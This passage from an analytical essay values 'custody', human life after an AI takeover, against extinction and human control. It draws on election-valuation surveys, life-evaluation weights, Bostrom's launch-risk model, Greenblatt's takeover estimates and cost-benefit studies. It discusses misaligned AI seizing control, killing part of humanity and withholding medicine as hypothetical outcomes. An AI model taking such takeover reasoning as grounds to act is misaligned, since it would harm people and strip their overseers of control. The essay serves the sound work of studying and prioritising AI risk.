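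Elections are closer to what humanity would lose in custody. Adserà, Arenas and Boix (2023) surveyed about 2,000 people in each of Brazil, France and the United States for *Estimating the value of democracy relative to other institutional and economic outcomes*. Each person compared seven pairs of imaginary societies that differed at random in whether they had free elections, how much the respondent would earn, how rich and equal they were, whether they had public health insurance, and whether effort or connections mattered more for getting ahead.

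When two societies differed only in whether they held elections, about three-quarters of people were predicted to prefer the one that did. To make up for losing elections, the average respondent would need extra income equal to 168 percent of the national average in Brazil, 219 percent in the United States and 236 percent in France. The highest income respondents were shown was 1.25 times the national average, so these figures assume that additional income stays just as valuable to people far above that level.

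The same researchers later ran a similar experiment in eight countries, with personal incomes up to about 2.8 times the national average. *The Value of Income, Safety and Elections across the World* (Adsera, Arenas and Boix, 2026) puts the median American's price at 119 percent of average income, a little over half the earlier figure. The methods differ somewhat, but the wider range of incomes makes the newer figure more believable.

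To go without free elections, the median respondent wanted an extra 27 percent of average income in urban China, 46 percent in urban India, 90 percent in Mexico and 170 percent in Argentina. A respondent's country accounted for more than half of the explained variation in how much people valued elections, but less than a third for income or safety. People who have never had free elections may not know what they are missing, or people who grew up with them may have learned to value them beyond what they add to their lives, and the survey doesn't show which is true.

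Custody might also offer things that people value as much as elections. In most of the eight countries, going from often to rarely being afraid to walk alone at night was worth about 95 percent of average income, close to what elections were worth to respondents in Mexico. An AI that ended street crime could make up for the loss of elections for many respondents, provided they were not afraid of the AI.

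These prices reflect more than a person's own welfare. Someone may want elections for her neighbours' sake, or because a government that must win votes is less likely to jail her. The second reason overlaps with the risk that an AI later takes away individual freedom. If the quality weight already includes that risk, adding the full price of elections counts part of it twice.

### From a survey answer to a quality weight

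To turn a ladder score into a quality weight, we have to decide which score stands for a life neither worth having nor worth avoiding. Call this neutral score *n*. If a typical life today scores 5.5 and a life in custody scores *L*, the quality weight is

***q* = (*L* − *n*) / (5.5 − *n*)**

Suppose custody lowers the score by one point, to 4.5. If 0 is neutral, *q* is 4.5 / 5.5, or 0.82, a loss of 18 percent of each year's value. If 2 is neutral, *q* is 2.5 / 3.5, or 0.71, a loss of 29 percent. If 4 is neutral, *q* is 0.5 / 1.5, or 0.33, a loss of two-thirds. The higher the neutral score, the less good a typical life contains to begin with, so the same fall removes a larger share of it.

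The survey has no question about which score is neutral. Putting neutral at 0 implies that even the worst life a person can imagine for herself is no worse than being dead, which is hard to believe of a life of constant torture. Putting it at 4 implies that the average person in 13 countries, including Egypt and Ethiopia, would be better off dead, and few people there seem to think so. Putting it at 2 implies this only for Afghanistan, where the average is 1.45. A neutral score between 0 and 2 therefore seems reasonable, though a somewhat higher one is possible.

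If an American would accept 119 percent more income in return for losing elections, the loss is about as bad for her as multiplying her income by 2.19 is good. Helliwell and colleagues estimate that life evaluation rises by 0.297 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of national income per person. Losing elections is then as bad as losing 0.297 × ln(2.19), or 0.23, points of life evaluation. This may be too low, because their estimate leaves out the good that income does through better health and stronger social support. If income did twice as much good, the loss would be twice as large.

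The table applies these steps to several of the results. It assumes a typical score of 5.5 and treats each rung of the ladder as equally valuable.

| What people lose | Fall in points | Loss if 0 is neutral | Loss if 2 is neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elections, at the Chinese price (2026) | 0.07 | 1% | 2% |
| Elections, at the American price (2026) | 0.23 | 4% | 7% |
| Elections, at the French price (2023) | 0.36 | 7% | 10% |
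| Satisfaction with freedom falls from 80% to 20%, emotions held constant | 0.44 | 8% | 13% |
| The same fall, emotions not held constant | 0.93 | 17% | 27% |
| Satisfaction with freedom falls from 100% to 0% | 1.55 | 28% | 44% |

### A range for the loss

A loss of 5 to 30 percent of each year's quality seems defensible, if people in custody are otherwise about as healthy, safe and well off as they are now. The low end suits custody like Mara's, in which people still run their own lives but lose something like elections. The high end suits custody in which an AI also restricts where people live, what work they do or whom they may meet. The quality weight of 0.9 used for Mara means a 10 percent loss, which is towards the low end of this range.

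People alive today have 372 billion years left. A 5 percent loss in the value of those years would be equivalent to losing 19 billion typical years, and a 30 percent loss would be equivalent to losing 112 billion. If everyone survived the takeover, custody would still be worth 260 to 353 billion typical years more than extinction. If about 65 percent survived, as Greenblatt guesses, it would be worth roughly 170 to 230 billion more. For Mara, 40 years in custody would be worth 28 to 38 typical years.

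The range could easily be wrong at both ends. Someone who cares as little about elections as the median Chinese respondent might lose only 1 or 2 percent. If nearly everyone became dissatisfied with their freedom, the loss could exceed 40 percent. Setting the neutral score at 3 would also raise the 27 percent in the table to 37 percent. But to make life not worth living, custody would have to do something much worse to people than take away the kinds of control researchers have studied.

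### Why life under an AI might not fit the evidence

Much of what people know about losing freedom comes from cases where the keepers were cruel, poor or both. Jails are often crowded and violent. In Afghanistan, the Taliban now bar women from most schooling and many jobs, and life evaluation has fallen by almost 2.7 points since the 2013 *World Happiness Report*. Afghan women rate their lives 1.26 on average. The national average is 1.45, which implies an average of about 1.6 for men, so even those not subject to the restrictions on women are miserable. War, hunger and fear probably explain much of the fall. An AI could keep people fed and safe with very little of its resources, so comparisons with jails and dictatorships may make AI custody look worse than it would be.

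An AI in control could also make people rich. If the estimated relationship between national income and life evaluation held at every income level, income would have to rise about 23-fold to make up for a 0.93-point fall in life evaluation. The average person's income would then be far above that of any country today, so nobody can check whether the relationship still holds there. No human government could realistically deliver such an increase, but an AI that controlled most of the world's industry might need only a small share of its output to do so.

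People also adapt, and while the experiment in Hamden measured happiness within weeks, a survivor of a takeover would have decades to adjust. Today's children would spend most of their lives in custody. If they stopped minding, a hedonist would say that the loss had shrunk. But people rate their lives on the ladder by comparing them with the best possible life for them, so someone in custody might keep giving her life a 6 because she had stopped imagining anything better. She could still lack some of the autonomy she used to have, which is on Hooker's list of goods.

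The evidence on wellbeing is also limited because nearly all of it concerns individual control. The surveys on elections are the main exception, but people in a country without elections still have human rulers, who may share their language and religion and will eventually die. Someone content under a king might find it humiliating to live under an AI, while someone else might prefer the AI if its rule was fairer and less demanding.

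No human group has lived under a keeper far more capable than any human and able to give people almost anything they needed. Colonial rulers had better weapons than the people they conquered, but they were no cleverer, and they wanted land and labour. Parents are far more capable than small children, but the children grow up. Nursing-home residents, prisoners and people under dictators live in a world where other humans are free. A nursing-home resident in Hamden could give up every decision about her own day and still expect her grandchildren to help decide the country's future. Under AI custody, nobody's grandchildren could do that, and none of these studies asked people how much that loss would matter to them.

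## What the valuation implies for choices that risk both outcomes

The custody ratio compares outcomes as if people could pick one, but a law or research project makes some outcomes slightly more likely and others slightly less. The ratio shows which of those changes is worth most to people alive now.

### Which risk to reduce first

If extinction is worth 0 and human control is worth 1, custody is worth the custody ratio, *R*. Moving one percentage point of probability from extinction to custody then gains *R*, and moving one point from custody to human control gains 1 − *R*, where the unit is the value of moving one point from extinction to human control. If both moves take the same resources, preventing extinction takes priority over keeping humans in control when *R* is above one half, and the reverse is true when *R* is below one half.

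Suppose people would live equally long in custody and under human control, but *R* is 0.7 because some would die in the takeover and later years would be slightly worse. With 372 billion life-years at stake, moving one percentage point of probability from extinction to custody is worth 2.6 billion typical years, while moving one from custody to human control is worth 1.1 billion.

| Custody ratio | Example | Extinction to custody | Custody to human control | Priority |
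|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Equal lifespans, some deaths and lower quality | 0.70 | 0.30 | Survival |
| 0.03 | Only humans in control have life-extending medicine | 0.03 | 0.97 | Control |
| 0.56 | The same, with a 3% discount rate | 0.56 | 0.44 | Survival |

The ratios of 0.03 and 0.56 describe the same future, in which people live 40 more years in custody or 1,400 under human control. Someone who values a person's later years as much as earlier ones should work mainly on preventing a takeover. Discounting later years by more than about 2.4 percent a year is enough to reverse that priority, so someone who uses a 3 percent rate should work mainly on surviving a takeover.

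But if only 65 percent of people survive the takeover, the ratio of 0.56 falls to 0.36, and control comes first again. The discount rate would then have to reach about 8 percent to put survival first.

Without discounting, if everyone survived and life was equally good, survival would take priority once the chance of the AI sharing its medicine was about half the chance of people having that medicine under human control. If 65 percent survived and the quality weight was 0.9, the first chance would have to be about 85 percent of the second.

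The two moves may also require different amounts of resources. If moving a percentage point of probability from extinction to custody takes a third of the resources needed to move one from custody to human control, preventing extinction takes priority whenever *R* is above one quarter.

Some policies reduce the chance of extinction but also reduce the chance that humans stay in control. Suppose developers train an AI to care slightly about people and, as a result, become careless about preventing a takeover. At a ratio of 0.7, each percentage point cut from the chance of extinction makes up for losing at most 2.3 points from the chance of human control. At a ratio of 0.03, it makes up for losing only 0.03 points.

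People could also try to make custody better. Suppose custody has a 30 percent chance, and a project raises the chance that the AI would share its medicine from 10 to 20 percent. If people were certain to have the medicine under human control, the project would be worth almost as much as moving 3 percentage points of probability from extinction to human control. That is more than three times the gain from moving one point from custody to human control. Nobody knows how to run such a project, but it would be valuable even if it didn't prevent any takeovers.

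### Does it matter how many people a takeover kills?

In Redwood Research's notes, Greenblatt writes that whether people expect a takeover to kill 25 percent of humanity or 90 percent probably shouldn't change their actions much on "typical worldviews". Even if humanity survived, he says, the future would probably be much less good, because much worse things would happen with the "cosmic endowment", the resources of the wider universe.

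This makes sense if most of what matters is what a civilisation could eventually do with those resources. A misaligned AI would control them whether or not it spared people on Earth, so the custody ratio would be close to zero. Total utilitarians usually reason this way.

For someone who counts only existing people, the share of them killed in an AI takeover can matter a great deal. Suppose survivors would live as long under AI custody as under human control, and each year in custody were worth 0.9 as much. A takeover that killed 25 percent of people would then preserve 68 percent of the value of human control, while one that killed 90 percent would preserve 9 percent. Preventing the deadlier takeover would be worth 2.8 times as much as preventing the other, which should affect how much risk people accept in return for AI's benefits.

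Greenblatt's remark could still be right on a person-affecting view if the AI withheld medicine that people would have had under human control. Without discounting, the takeover would then destroy 98 percent of the value in one case and more than 99 percent in the other.

### Speed against safety

The choice changes when avoiding a takeover means delaying advanced AI, because people keep dying during the delay. Bostrom noted in 2003 that total and person-affecting utilitarians should judge such a delay differently. For a total utilitarian, reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years, because galaxies last for billions of years. Someone who counts only existing people has to weigh the risk of extinction against the risk that those people die of old age before the technology arrives.

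Bostrom's 2026 paper puts numbers on that balance. He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. His simplest model compares launching now with never launching. Without superintelligence, people live another 40 years on average. If they launch it, everyone dies at once with probability *x*, and otherwise people live another 1,400 years. Launching raises average remaining life if

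**(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40**

which is true whenever *x* is below about 97 percent. If life after a successful launch were twice as good as life now, the limit would be 98.6 percent. If the launch added only 20 years to people's lives, Bostrom's limit would be 33 percent.

These limits are as sensitive to discounting as the custody ratio is. At a 3 percent discount rate, the 97 percent limit falls to 44 percent, or to about 30 percent if the calculation uses the actual ages of the world's population instead of a constant death rate.

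Most of the paper is about when to launch. Each year of waiting makes the AI safer, but some people die who would otherwise have lived for centuries. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch, *m*₁ the rate after a successful one, and *g* the continuous yearly rate at which safety work reduces the risk. Without discounting, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

**(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *g*)**

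If safety work removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year, *g* is 0.105 and people should launch once the risk has fallen to 19 percent. Starting from 50 percent, that takes 9.4 years. In more elaborate versions of the model, researchers learn fastest once they have the finished system to study. Bostrom therefore suggests building the system quickly and then pausing, often for months or a few years, before full deployment. He also warns that a badly run pause could backfire, for example by pushing development into secret military programmes.

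The model probably overstates the harm of waiting. Bostrom sets *m*₀ at 1/40, which means that 2.5 percent of people, or about 208 million, die every year. The real figure is lower, about 62 million or 0.75 percent, because most deaths come in old age. With the actual rate, the formula delays the launch until risk falls to 6 percent rather than 19 percent. If risk starts at 50 percent, the wait would be 18 to 20 years instead of nine, depending on how much the death rate rises as people now alive get older.

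This correction doesn't affect the 97 percent limit, which depends on total remaining life and not on how many people die in the next few years. But few governments face a choice between launching today and never launching, so the results about waiting are more relevant to them.

### If the AI is certain to be misaligned

So far "doom" has meant that everyone dies. In a footnote, Bostrom says it could instead mean the expected fraction of people who die at the launch. He adds that the tolerable chance of misalignment could exceed 97 percent, and plausibly reach 100 percent, because a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone.

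Bostrom's claim is about custody, although he doesn't use the word. If the tolerable chance of misalignment is 100 percent, existing people would do better on average under a superintelligence that was certain to be misaligned than if nobody ever built one. That requires survivors to live long and well enough to make up for everyone who dies.

Let *A* be the average value of a successful launch, *N* the value of never launching, and *M* the value of a misaligned launch. The highest tolerable chance of misalignment is

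**(*A* − *N*) / (*A* − *M*)**

or 100 percent if *M* is at least as large as *N*. The table assumes that half of all people survive a misaligned launch, roughly as Greenblatt guesses for a takeover. Years without superintelligence and years after a successful launch both have a quality of 1.

| Life for those who survive a misaligned launch | Tolerable chance, no discounting | Tolerable chance, 3% discount |
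|---|---|---|
| Nobody survives | 97% | 44% |
| 40 years at a quality of 0.9 | 98% | 59% |
| 1,400 years at 0.9 | 100% | 80% |
| 1,400 years at 0.05 | 99.6% | 45% |
| 1,400 years at −0.25 | 86% | 39% |
| 1,400 years at −1 | 65% | 29% |

The undiscounted limit barely changes if survivors have ordinary lifespans. When half of all people die and the rest live as long as they would have anyway, the average person loses years of life. The limit stays above 97 percent only because even a 2 percent chance of a successful launch is worth 28 years.

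For the acceptable risk of misalignment to reach 100 percent, Bostrom has to assume that the AI might share its medicine, but the chance can be small. If a year in custody has a quality of 0.9, a 4 percent chance that survivors live for 1,400 years is enough. Launching an AI that was certain to be misaligned would then give existing people more years on average than never building one, even though half of them would die in the takeover. At a 3 percent discount rate, this would not hold even if the AI were certain to share its medicine.

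The conclusion also requires that long lives in custody are not miserable. One reader complains that Bostrom leaves out outcomes much worse than death, such as inescapable servitude. An AI that can keep people healthy for centuries can also keep them alive while they suffer. If survivors lived for 1,400 years at a quality of −1, the tolerable chance would be 65 percent, well below the figure for universal death.

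The 100 percent figure is therefore a poor reason to be relaxed about misalignment. Even if misaligned launches turned out well for survivors on average, people could usually do much better by waiting for a safer system.

### Killing most people so that a few live for centuries

Another reader objects to the footnote about the fraction who die. Suppose someone could kill 97 percent of humanity and give the remaining 3 percent another 1,400 years each. The average is 42 years per person, slightly more than the 40 they would have otherwise. In the simple model, this plan is equivalent to a launch with a 97 percent chance of killing everyone, but almost everybody would find the plan horrifying.

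The reader adds that Bostrom's gamble is worse in one way, because it has a 97 percent chance of leaving nobody alive, while survivors under the plan could have children and humanity would continue.

Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only when a launch raises life expectancy, and that it would be misleading to call a 97 percent risk acceptable. The model leaves out diminishing value and how benefits are distributed. He also thinks that killing a random part of the population could be morally different from letting technology advance, even if the expected results were identical. Egalitarians could also object that the killing would leave some people with vastly more life than others.

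If extra years have diminishing value, the highest acceptable risk of death is lower, but the killing and the gamble are still valued equally. On Bostrom's middle estimate, 1,400 years of life are worth 14 times as much as 40, so a 3 percent chance of them is worth only 0.42 of an ordinary life. Both the killing and the gamble would then leave people worse off in expectation. If the risk of death were 90 percent instead of 97, both would again count as improvements. To judge them differently, someone has to care about equality, how people die, or whether humanity continues.

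The objection is especially relevant to custody because the takeovers Greenblatt expects fall between these cases. In many of them, an AI kills a large part of humanity and the rest survive. A calculation in which the survivors' extra centuries offset those deaths permits something close to the reader's plan. Anyone who refuses to trade lives this way should consider deaths separately before adding up years.

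### Children, parents and the rest of humanity

Several readers think the model ignores most of what existing people care about. One lists wanting their children to have happy lives, wanting the world not to end, and wanting to live in a world they understand.

Bostrom had already considered concern for family. A grandmother might prefer a later launch because her grandchildren have many years to lose, but her grandchildren might prefer an earlier one because she has few left. He thinks these preferences roughly cancel out. He says wanting the world not to end belongs in a separate analysis of extinction risk. He also says AI could help people understand their world better than they do now.

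If many living people want humanity to continue, it is hard to justify ignoring that wish. On a desire-based account of welfare, extinction would then be worse for them than just losing their remaining years. Readers disagree about how strong the wish is. One calls it "really quite strong" and points to rules for storing nuclear waste that are designed for centuries ahead. Another answers that birth rates are falling, and that people in one survey did not find extinction uniquely bad when asked in the simplest way.

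The wish for humanity to survive would raise the custody ratio, since humanity continues under both custody and human control. If its survival were worth 10 typical years to each living person, an illustrative ratio of 28.8/40 (0.72) would become 38.8/50 (0.78). The ratio of 40/1,400 would hardly change. People who mainly want humans to govern themselves would lose that under custody too, so for them the ratio would rise less or even fall.

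Another objection is that the same reasoning would have justified every earlier generation in staking everything on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom's arithmetic doesn't quite imply that, because a gamble on 1,400 years needs at least a 3 percent chance of success, and no medieval alchemist could offer one. But if a medieval king could have offered such a chance, with extinction if it failed, the undiscounted model would have favoured accepting. Accepting would probably have meant that no one born since ever existed. Someone who finds that conclusion absurd gives future generations at least some weight.

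One of Bostrom's supporters, who would give existing people even more priority than Bostrom does, argues that delaying AI could deprive billions of people, including his critics' own parents, of treatments that would have saved them. He also rejects any morality in which possible future people are so numerous that everyone alive barely counts. But he admits that his case for speed depends largely on the risk being low. Others reply that fast development could also harm existing people through mass unemployment or concentrated power, so even someone who counted only the living might want to slow down.

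### Who decides, and who has more to lose

In *full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent. He thinks at least a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. He expects most ordinary people would find it absurd to be asked what chance of an AI apocalypse they would accept in return for living to 1,000. He rejects overriding them because someone has calculated that they would benefit, which he sees as a kind of paternalism.

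Häggström also accuses Bostrom of making a case for speed while leaving himself free to answer any objection by saying he was only exploring one moral view. Bostrom chose to publish this analysis first and leave the one covering future generations for later, and Häggström thinks he should take responsibility for that choice.

In reply to a reader who raised similar points, Bostrom said that a patient can make the final decision about surgery and still want someone to analyse the risks. He repeated that the person-affecting view is not the whole truth and conceded that people might well quote the paper as a vague argument for going faster.

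Häggström's point about consent is a strong objection to a company that would launch because the average is positive, but it does not show that the average is wrong. Delay also affects people who never agreed to it, including those who die while waiting for treatment. Those people would die of diseases they already face, however, whereas a launch would impose a new danger on everyone.

An average also hides disagreements between age groups. Bostrom says the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable. Without discounting, the limit is 95 percent for an eight-year-old with 70 years left and 99.4 percent for an 80-year-old with 8.5 years left. At a 3 percent discount rate, the limits fall to about 10 percent for the child and 77 percent for the 80-year-old, if each would otherwise live exactly that many years. A launch with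 a 40 percent risk would then be a good bet for the 80-year-old and a very bad one for the child.

If the people in charge were always fairly young and healthy, they might keep putting off the launch. Bostrom points out that by the time the chosen date arrived, a new group could have replaced them, with its own reasons to wait. He expects competition between developers to make this unlikely, but thinks it could happen if a single international body had control.

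### What safety is worth paying for

The same valuation can show how cost-effective it is to reduce extinction risk. In *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, Lewis assumes a 1 percent risk of extinction over the century, spread evenly across the years, and supposes that spending $1 billion a year would cut it to 0.99 percent. He estimates a cost of $1,500 to $26,000 per life-year saved, with a mean of $9,200.

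That is more expensive than the best global health programmes, but it compares well with what rich countries pay for additional healthcare. Lewis concludes that reducing extinction risk is probably a good buy on a person-affecting view, though not the best one. He thinks his assumptions about the risk and how easily people can reduce it are fairly conservative. If the yearly risk were ten times higher and the same amount of money reduced it by the same proportion, each life-year would cost a tenth as much.

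The price of a year of life also depends on which outcome is avoided and which replaces it. Suppose $1 billion shifts a one-in-a-million chance from extinction to custody, where everyone survives and 8.3 billion people live 40 more typical years. Each expected year of life costs about $3,000. If the same money shifted that chance from custody to human control, and the medicine were available only under human control, each extra expected year would cost about $90.

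Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, make a similar case using the methods the US government already applies to road safety and pollution. They consider a set of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They expect these measures to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to reduce the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points.

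With fewer than 9 billion people in the world, each American would have at least a 5/9 chance of dying in such a catastrophe. The measures would therefore save at least 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million per life, the lowest value the Department of Transportation uses, that is worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting the whole benefit at 7 percent a year for ten years reduces it to $646 billion, still well above the cost.

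About 80 percent of the life-years saved would go to Americans who are already alive, so their share is worth about $517 billion. A government could therefore justify the spending without counting foreigners or future generations. With less cautious assumptions, including a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, Shulman and Thornley find benefits of more than 20 times the cost.

The weakest step is the 0.1-point reduction, which they support mainly by arguing that it is a low bar. It is easier to accept for AI alone, because AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the budget. At their cautious valuation, spending that much would be worthwhile if it had about a 1 in 65,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe.

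Their method leaves out most of the harm of custody because it puts a dollar value on deaths but not on lost control. A takeover that killed 35 percent of humanity would also fall short of their figure of 5 billion deaths. One way to price custody is to use their alternative figure of $100,000 per year of healthy life. Americans would have about 14.6 billion life-years at stake, so a 10 percent loss in the quality of those years would cost $146 trillion. Reducing the chance of that loss in ten years' time by 0.1 percentage points would be worth about $74 billion today at the 7 percent discount rate, even if the takeover shortened nobody's life.

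Shulman and Thornley recommend that governments use ordinary cost-benefit analysis to decide how much to spend on reducing existential risk, because most voters would reject a policy that treated the nonexistence of future generations as an overwhelming moral loss. Under such a policy, a government could have to impose extreme sacrifices on people today for a tiny reduction in risk. It might cut pensions and medical care to pay for underground colonies whose members are trained to rebuild civilisation. Shulman and Thornley think cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much. They would still let governments build refuges that mainly help later generations, to the extent that people alive today are willing to pay for them.
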